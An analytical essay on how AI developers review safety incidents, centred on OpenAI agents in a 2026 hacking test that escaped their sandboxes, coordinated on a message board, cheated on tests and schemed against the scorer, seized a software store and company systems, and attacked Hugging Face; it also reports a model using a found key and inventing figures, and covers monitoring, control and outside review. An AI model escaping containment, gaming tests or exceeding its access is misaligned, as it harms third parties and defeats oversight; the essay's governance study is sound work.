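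The agents used the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. When responders investigated the next day, they found accounts the agents had created and other signs of a full takeover. They shut the store down, kept a copy of its contents, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known weak points and rebuilt it. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response didn't know the board existed or understand what the agents' messages to one another meant, even though responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

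OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July (UTC), agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. They attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

OpenAI took another week to find out that it was responsible. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alarm flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, where the agents had by then gained control of some of the company's systems. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already cancelled two while dealing with the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment when OpenAI learned of its responsibility. The company disclosed its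 part on 21 July.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised OpenAI's change of corporate structure, points out that OpenAI realised what had happened only after Hugging Face had gone public. That order of events is right, although OpenAI's own alarm about its own systems started the investigation. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have taken even longer to realise what had happened.

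### Where a working review would have changed the outcome

A review in late May would have left the most time before the attack, more than six weeks. But the signs were weakest then, and agents had cheated at tests before. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A team that sees a problem every week may stop treating it as a problem. Asking what people had intended would have helped, because OpenAI clearly had not given many of these agents permission to go online or talk to one another. Even if the review had changed nothing else, it could have left a record for the responders of 27 June to find.

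By 27 June the evidence was much stronger. The responders knew which test the agents came from and what they were doing with the store. A meeting the next morning with the security, alignment and testing teams might have reversed the advice to carry on. Even if it hadn't, more people would have learned about the message board.

I think the best opportunity came between 5 and 7 July. The store was offline, the responders had saved its contents, and the company had opened a formal security incident. They repaired the known flaws that had let the agents in, but seem to have spent less effort on why the agents were trying to get out. Anyone who had read the old board would have seen agents with blocked tasks asking one another for help, and would have expected them to look for another way out after the repairs.

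The test itself made this likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A pre-mortem on 7 July could have begun with "It is next week, and the agents have escaped again." Somebody might well have asked what an agent does when it can't solve its task and hasn't been taught to give up.

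A review would probably not have found the new flaw, which nobody knew about, but it could have set a condition for restarting the tests. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The days when the tests were off were a good time to ask the double-loop question of whether a developer should ever test so capable a model without such monitoring.

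OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity with its expanded monitoring switched on. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, Business Today reported. OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the version available on 7 July might have taken longer or missed more. Even so, that version would have had more than a day to detect something before the break-in.

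A review would still have been worth holding on 17 July. It would have been too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters two days later. OpenAI's staff knew that agents had recently taken over the software store, and some knew that agents had reached the internet. Together, those facts should have made somebody wonder who had attacked Hugging Face.

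People at OpenAI noticed the problem and looked into it but did not pass on what they found, though nothing in the public record shows that anyone hid a warning. Psychological safety alone would not have fixed this, since an employee can be willing to speak up without knowing who needs to hear. OpenAI's account of the long-running model shows that the company could also respond well to a warning.

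### What OpenAI and the outside reviewers examined

OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August. In the report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it wrote that they "should have". It also stated in the summary that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident.

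As an after-action review, the report is very good on what happened and why the agents behaved as they did, but much weaker on the people involved. It traces the agents' actions almost hour by hour, but doesn't include who approved the restart on 7 July or what the staff on call thought they would lose by stopping the test in June. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing its handling of alignment incidents separately.

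Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to a METR text reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

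Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheat. OpenAI's summary adds that this effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents had found an answer, although they had read online that the scorer did.

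The review period excluded the sightings in May, the advice of 27 June and the late discovery, so the outside reviewers could explain the agents' motives but could not judge most of the company's decisions. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing further that was important to its conclusions. That is reassuring about the published text, but it doesn't make up for the review's narrow scope. By contrast, when an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides for itself how far back to look.

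The Decoder reported that METR had made a broader request in July, asking AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's board safety committee heard about the earlier warnings.

### The search through old records

OpenAI also used its newest monitoring methods to search millions of records from earlier training and testing for behaviour like that of the Hugging Face agents. It found that during one training run that helped produce the main model behind the attack, agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and the training had rewarded some of this. The records of that ordinary training run therefore contained a warning sign that an earlier review could have found.

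Outside researchers found another case first. In early September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had seen around 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't told the public about the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month, the company revealed that its agents had accessed data from some American government websites, as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

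On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. In one, a model found an exposed access key online and used it without permission to try to look up earnings figures. When that failed, it made the figures up. OpenAI had discovered several of the six on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. That was sixteen weeks before it published them, and about a day before the agents got online through the software store. So OpenAI was already finding this kind of misbehaviour in May but lacked a dependable way to tell others about it.

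### The disclosure deadlines and the new rules for stopping

When OpenAI published the six incidents, it acknowledged that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a procedure to replace this practice.

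Any OpenAI employee may now flag a suspected case. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether it needs investigation (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). OpenAI will publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12, according to Fried and Sabin's (2026) *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*. Larger investigations, mostly complex cases that involve other companies, have no fixed limit, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Legal and security obligations can delay the details of any case. An employee who wants a case disclosed and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

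The deadlines would almost certainly not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which would have counted as a larger investigation. They would have mattered more in May. If someone had flagged the message board on 26 May and OpenAI had given the case 12 business days, the public would have read about it by around 11 June, more than two weeks before the alarm that on-call staff decided not to act on. This assumes that someone would have flagged one agent's odd behaviour and that senior leaders would have thought it worth pursuing, the same judgements that failed the first time. However, writing for publication does force people to establish what happened.

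OpenAI has signed a European code that requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen. Those reports go to regulators rather than the public, and a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category well, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. OpenAI's framework covers some of that gap, but only for as long as the company wants it to. Before the framework came out, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws don't cover such events and that expanding them would be a more durable solution.

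The new rules for stopping work may prove more important than the deadlines. When the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone now has to justify continuing, whereas on 27 June someone had to justify stopping. The responders that day had confirmed what the agents were doing, so they couldn't have justified continuing by calling the alert false. The rule would have helped only if the system had rated the alert that severe.

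The monitoring has had one real test so far. Business Today reported that when a model in training reached the internet through the DNS flaw in September, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI had not tuned the system on that event, though the account still comes from the company.

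Other changes were less definite when OpenAI announced them. It said in August that it would define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Its published plan for this gave neither deadlines nor named owners, which an army facilitator would have asked for before ending the session.

If the reporting framework works, OpenAI will probably publish more incidents than before, just as the better-led hospital units in Edmondson's study reported more errors. If critics treat every new report as proof that the company is getting less safe, its managers will have a reason to publish fewer.

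## Reviews on a fixed calendar and the outside checks on them

The main attraction of a calendar review is that a manager who would rather publish less will find it much harder to hold back a report with a due date than one nobody expects. Anthropic has published the rules of its own review cycle in some detail, so outsiders can compare what the company does with what it promised.

### Anthropic's cycle, step by step

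Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models and conduct as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every model in public use on that date. It must also cover a model used only inside the company if Anthropic has determined that the model poses significantly more risk, from misalignment or from automated research, than the models in earlier reports. An internal model that does large-scale research entirely on its own is always covered.

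Anthropic added the coverage date in July so that staff would not have to work last-minute developments into a long document. It also means a report can be 30 days out of date when it is published. Since up to six months can pass between reports, readers may be relying on evidence that is seven months old just before a new one comes out.

Besides the 30-day analysis of a riskier internal model, Anthropic must also produce an analysis between reports whenever it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when the company concludes that the internal model is riskier, not when staff start using it, so the company can delay the analysis without breaking any rule if it is slow or reluctant to reach that conclusion.

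After the experts draft a report and colleagues criticise it, Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who approve the report. The internal criticism also goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a good rule because directors can see what the report's critics inside the company thought, even if the final draft leaves it out.

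The report must also describe any important case in which Anthropic departed from the safeguards described in the previous report, and re-examine decisions made since then to start using risky models internally. Anthropic has to disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Until July, under the policy, all staff with regular security clearance received it, but they now get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and the change reduces the number who can do so.

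When a report goes to outside reviewers, they receive it within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The policy makes this review compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't properly assess the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, which gives it considerable influence over when the compulsory review applies. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

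Anthropic also schedules checks on compliance with its policy. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board's quarterly updates include the reports that turned out to be unfounded. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first in another annual series. Each report assesses the company against its charter and ends with comments from the trust.

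### Whether the schedule has held

Anthropic ran a pilot before committing to such reviews. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Two colleagues and METR reviewed the pilot.

Anthropic published the first Risk Report under the present system on 24 February 2026. The second followed on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The 171-day gap was about ten days shorter than the six-month limit, so Anthropic met the first deadline it set itself, though a single interval can't establish a habit. The third report is due by the middle of February 2027.

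The August report also covers only the period up to 15 July, 30 days before publication, which is the longest gap the policy allows. During that gap Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5, and disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during three hacking tests. The policy did not require the report to cover either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely and writes as thezvi (2026), remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while.

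Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment as a chain of eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that existing safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. One part contains Claude's review of the assessment, although the chapter is about whether Claude can be trusted.

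The duty to look back uncovered a lapse in Anthropic's safeguards. The Next Web reported that over eleven months the company had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off. Anthropic also downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February. It first put such filters on its products in May 2025, so the eleven-month gap almost certainly included February 2026, when the first Risk Report assessed its safeguards.

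The February report also missed an incident involving Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model it assessed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) relates that an early version of the model gained access to an outside organisation's systems during a hacking test in January 2026. The company did not learn of the break-in until August. A due date makes staff write down what they know, but it does much less to make them search for problems they haven't noticed.

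### The deadline that moved

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. A year later, the company checked its own compliance and found that it had finished the latest round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The next version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months.

Anthropic made the change to improve the quality of its tests. Testers need time to draw out what a model can do, and the company said that the three extra days had improved the results. According to its changelog, testing every three months had also led teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones and over better methods. The same check found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests with those gaps tend to understate a model's abilities and can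 wrongly suggest that it is safe, which is worse than testing reliably but only every six months.

The less friendly reading is that Anthropic missed a deadline by three days and gave itself three more months. It could instead have hired more testers, or kept a quick check every quarter and added a thorough one twice a year. Since Anthropic both sets the deadline and judges its own excuse for missing it, outsiders can't tell whether it made the change for good reasons or for convenience. The 30-day coverage rule of July 2026 also gave the company more time and had a sensible explanation.

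Anthropic's explanation is believable, and the company voluntarily disclosed a lapse that nobody outside would have noticed. But it should also have set a test for the longer interval, such as a promise to go back to three months if the six-monthly results were no better.

OpenAI's promise of a yearly review is harder to check. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, published on 15 April 2025, commits the company to reviewing the framework at least once a year and updating it if necessary. That version came almost 16 months after the first, and the next review was due by April 2026. OpenAI did not promise to publish the outcome of a review that led to no changes, so an unchanged framework could mean either that staff had reviewed it and found it adequate or that nobody had reviewed it. The rewrite of its safety rules that OpenAI announced in August 2026 was a response to the Hugging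 Face attack, regardless of the review schedule. The company could easily publish a dated note of who had reviewed the framework and what they had decided.

### How much can change between two reviews

If a measure of capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) between reviews *T* months apart. If *D* is four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months, 2.8 in six months and 8 in a year. A model that could complete two-hour tasks at one review would complete tasks of nearly six hours at a review six months later, and 16-hour tasks at a review a year later.

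The formula can also be used to set the interval between reviews. A company that wants to limit growth between reviews to a factor of *g* should hold them no more than *D* × log₂(*g*) months apart. With a four-month doubling time, it would need a review every four months to catch each doubling, and roughly every ten weeks to catch each 50% increase.

A fixed interval also allows more progress between reviews when progress speeds up. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the rate of progress, which the company defines as two years' progress in one. In this example, that would cut *D* from four months to two. Models would then improve eightfold between six-monthly reviews, as much as they previously did in a year.

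Risk may not grow at the same rate as capability. Suppose one kind of sabotage requires 40 hours of unbroken work. The model that started at two hours would reach that point after about 17 months. Reviewers at six and twelve months would see a large rise in capability but no change in this risk, which would appear before the 18-month review. Better safeguards can also reduce risk while capability rises. Risk can also jump while the model stays the same, for instance because somebody gives it access to new systems or leaves a filter off for eleven months. The doubling time is a reasonable guide to how quickly old test results become outdated, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model has become.

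### Dates, computing power and capability as triggers

A company can also tie its reviews to the computing power that goes into a model. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The policy set the six-month limit for improvements that developers make after the main training, because these can make a model more capable without much extra computing.

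A trigger of this kind makes reviews more frequent when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. If the rate of progress doubled, it would take less than four months, and reviews would come twice as often without any change to the policy. But computing power is only a rough sign of danger, and a company has to estimate how much its algorithms have improved.

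Capability is closer to what reviewers care about, but a company has to test a model to find out whether a capability trigger applies, so something else must prompt the test. The test results may also be unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

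Companies can also redefine a capability. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model that dramatically sped up research would not cross the threshold if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic reasonably argues that the threshold should mark the point where progress starts to accelerate itself. But the same threshold determines which models are "highly capable", so each revision can also change when outside review becomes compulsory.

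Capability triggers have one advantage over fixed dates, which is that they give a company a reason to build safeguards quickly and not just to finish a report. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by one of the people who developed the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, says the aim was to create a "forcing function". A company that had said it could not safely train a certain kind of model without certain safeguards would have a reason to hurry to build them. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the February 2026 rewrite of its policy and now relies partly on a published roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. In another post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

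A sensible policy would require a review at whichever trigger comes first. A fixed date ensures a review even when nobody believes anything has changed, and the other triggers can catch sudden changes between dates. Anthropic's current rules combine a date with capability triggers but no longer include a computing-power threshold.

### Review dates set by law

Unlike a company's own review deadlines, legal ones can be changed only by a legislature or a regulator. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

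The California law also covers models that the public can't use. Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The developer therefore again has partial control over the interval, but the office knows when to expect the summaries.

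New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a yearly review. It differs from the California law mainly in its deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The European code of practice sets dates for reviewing both the model and the framework, as OpenAI's six-monthly and yearly reviews show. It also asks signatories to run lighter tests between the full ones, at points they define in advance. These points can depend on time, computing power, the stage of development or the number of people with access to the model. The code therefore allows all the triggers discussed above, but again the developer chooses the details.

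| Source of the duty | What falls due | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic's policy | Outside check on whether it followed its procedures | About once a year |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Review of the framework | At least once a year |
| California's SB 53 | Review of the framework | At least once a year |
| California's SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer chooses |
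| New York's RAISE Act | Review of the framework | At least once a year |
| European code of practice | Assessment of the framework | At least once a year |
| European code of practice | Update to the report on the most capable models | Every six months, with exceptions |

The yearly deadlines are easy to meet. In the example above, capability grows eightfold in a year, and a developer can comply by reading its framework and deciding that it is still adequate. California's law does not require an independent auditor to check that decision. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly outside audit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

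### Who checks the reviewers

The three lines model is the standard way that large companies in other industries check the people in charge of risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, publishes the best-known version. The first line is the managers and teams whose work creates the risk. The second is specialists who advise and challenge them, such as a risk or compliance department. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board so that management can't easily suppress its findings.

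Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, applied the model to AI developers in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). In a later article, *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, he argued that internal auditors could identify safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also cautioned that audits slow work down, that senior managers can gain too much influence over them, and that they depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. This last problem is serious in AI because even specialists disagree about what a good test looks like.

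Suppose a developer promises to monitor every hacking test. The research team that runs the tests is the first line of defence, and the safety team that wrote the rule is the second. An internal auditor would pick 30 recent tests at random, look for the monitoring records, and tell the board that five had none. This doesn't require deep knowledge of AI. OpenAI did not use its misbehaviour monitoring on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and directors could have learned this from such a check before the attack.

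The lines overlap at Anthropic, where the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy's implementation, settles questions about what it means, approves Risk Reports and receives complaints about breaches. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it applies the policy, but doesn't specify who carries them out or whether the reviewers report to the board. The European code comes closer to Schuett's proposal, as it asks signatories to make somebody responsible for assurance, such as the head of internal audit.

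Internal auditors work for the company, so they may not notice an assumption that everyone there shares. An outside party can check whether the company kept its promises, test the models directly, or judge whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. Anthropic's yearly procedural check covers only whether the company kept its promises, so a company could pass it every year with weak tests as long as it ran them on time.

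### What METR found at Anthropic

METR checks whether the conclusions of the Risk Reports hold up. In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR saw some non-public material and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support that claim. METR published the review on 8 May in two versions, one of which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. So the review seems to have had some effect on the text, though it came out more than ten weeks after the report.

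METR reviewed two sections of the August report under different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the report to work from, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks. Still, a right of veto is hard to reconcile with the promise in Anthropic's policy that reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential. However, the agreement predated the company's more generous October terms, and this review may not have been a formal one under the policy.

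METR had extensive non-public data for the section on automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. The disagreement about the threshold still matters, because a developer that decides for itself when it has crossed a threshold also decides when the consequences of crossing it begin.

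These reviews appeared 67 and 83 days after the August report. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of receipt, which is probably unrealistic for a review that goes through the company's data. If Anthropic had published its next report after three months, the shortest interval in its policy, METR's November review would have come out only nine days before it. Outside review also comes too late to influence the decision to approve a report. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and may require this later. That would be a much bigger improvement than getting comments sooner after approval.

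The most concrete benefit so far came from preparing for METR's outside investigation, before METR had made any findings. In July 2026 Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests for break-ins and found three. In August, while putting together transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which included the January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

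### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment staff, along with company computers and office space. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

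NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. According to the wire report that NDTV carried, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

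Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority, and the bank can't choose them, send them home or set the terms of their access, whereas Anthropic chose METR and wrote the terms with it. Anthropic requires that evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially, and METR keeps this team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Those rules address financial ties and leaks, but they don't prevent an evaluator from going easy on a company in order to be invited back.

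Governments have so far asked for little more. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that appointed a weak auditor, or none, would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

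OpenAI presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter, thezvi, that the company did not mention Sam Altman's earlier, stronger pledge of employee-like access.

Apollo's engagement, which places six people at OpenAI for four months, is the longest with published terms. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether tough tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether subversion would be visible in their reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule is tighter for what employees tell the assessors, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.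 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may reveal the refusal.

Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but the agreed scope is narrower than it requested. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyse incidents inside the company, such as the Hugging Face attack.

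Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left he had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still bargaining over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised it, and that nobody had a good answer. The ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during a collaboration with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may lead other employees to tell outside assessors less.

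The critics are right about the pledge. OpenAI's assessors have no access to Slack, cannot contact staff freely and are there only for short pilots, whereas METR's team at Anthropic has terms much closer to an employee's. OpenAI responds that assessors receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and unreleased models, and that each assessment needs an agreed scope. Those resources are substantial, and no law required the company to share them.

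OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include a review of how test results affect model release decisions. None of the four assessments agreed in November checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. To count these assessors towards the accord's external auditor requirement, the company will have to add that task to their work or give it to somebody else.

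## Reviews that a model must pass before training, internal use and release

Release gates are a good place for an auditor to start when checking whether a developer follows its own safety rules. At a gate, someone has to approve the model or hold it back and should be able to show why, whereas a scheduled report can end without a decision.

### From evidence to decision

The team seeking approval for a model submits evidence, usually test scores, red-teaming results and a description of the safeguards. Reviewers have to judge how closely the tests resemble real use. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests in a paper published in November 2026. A model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user rephrases it several times.

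Reviewers then compare the evidence with a standard. A numerical standard, such as at most two unauthorised deletions in 200 trial jobs, is easy to check but may measure the wrong thing. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, reviewers instead judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That wording lets them consider evidence nobody planned for, but also makes it easier for an impatient colleague to persuade them to approve a model.

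The reviewers can pass the model, pass it with conditions, ask for more tests or refuse. OpenAI publicly made the last three of these decisions in 2026. It passed two models with conditions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted the strongest hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model at the time. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November it released GPT-6 Cyber, which it built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI asked for more tests when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and did smaller ones to gather more evidence of alignment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It refused to pass GPT-6.1 Astra.

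A model that passes a review with conditions is safe to use only while those conditions hold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters to block help with biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold for needing them. Contractors used Anthropic's models without such filters for eleven months, which shows that a condition can lapse after people stop thinking about the review.

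The record of each review should identify the exact version of the model that passed, the evidence, the conditions, who made the decision and who disagreed. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether an updated model is still the one the reviewers approved.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI stated in November 2026 that a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. At each stage, staff ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The protections they rely on change from stage to stage.

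At the research stage, reviewers can't yet rely on the model to behave safely, so they ask whether the sandbox would contain it if it misbehaved. When training frontier models, OpenAI now limits each model's privileges, isolates its work in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and cuts the whole cluster off from the live internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

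Before a model is deployed internally, reviewers have to judge whether staff can safely give it real access. A sandbox that cut the model off from the company's code would make it useless for much of the work, so OpenAI relies more on alignment, controls on what the model may do, and monitoring, which covers every internal deployment that uses tools.

Before external deployment, reviewers also have to consider outsiders who want to misuse the model. OpenAI's older procedures concentrated on this stage. In 2023 it had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft that approved the release of models above a certain capability, but OpenAI said at the time that the board did not decide whether to train them. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that focusing on release is no longer enough, because risks now emerge earlier,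 during development.

OpenAI says its decisions at all three stages "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, so the company could in principle advance a model without consulting the group.

### Capability and safeguard reports

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company splits its evidence on the most severe risks between two reports. The Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and the Safeguards Report describes the protections and how staff have checked that they work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and estimates the remaining risk. It can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections to the company's leaders, who decide.

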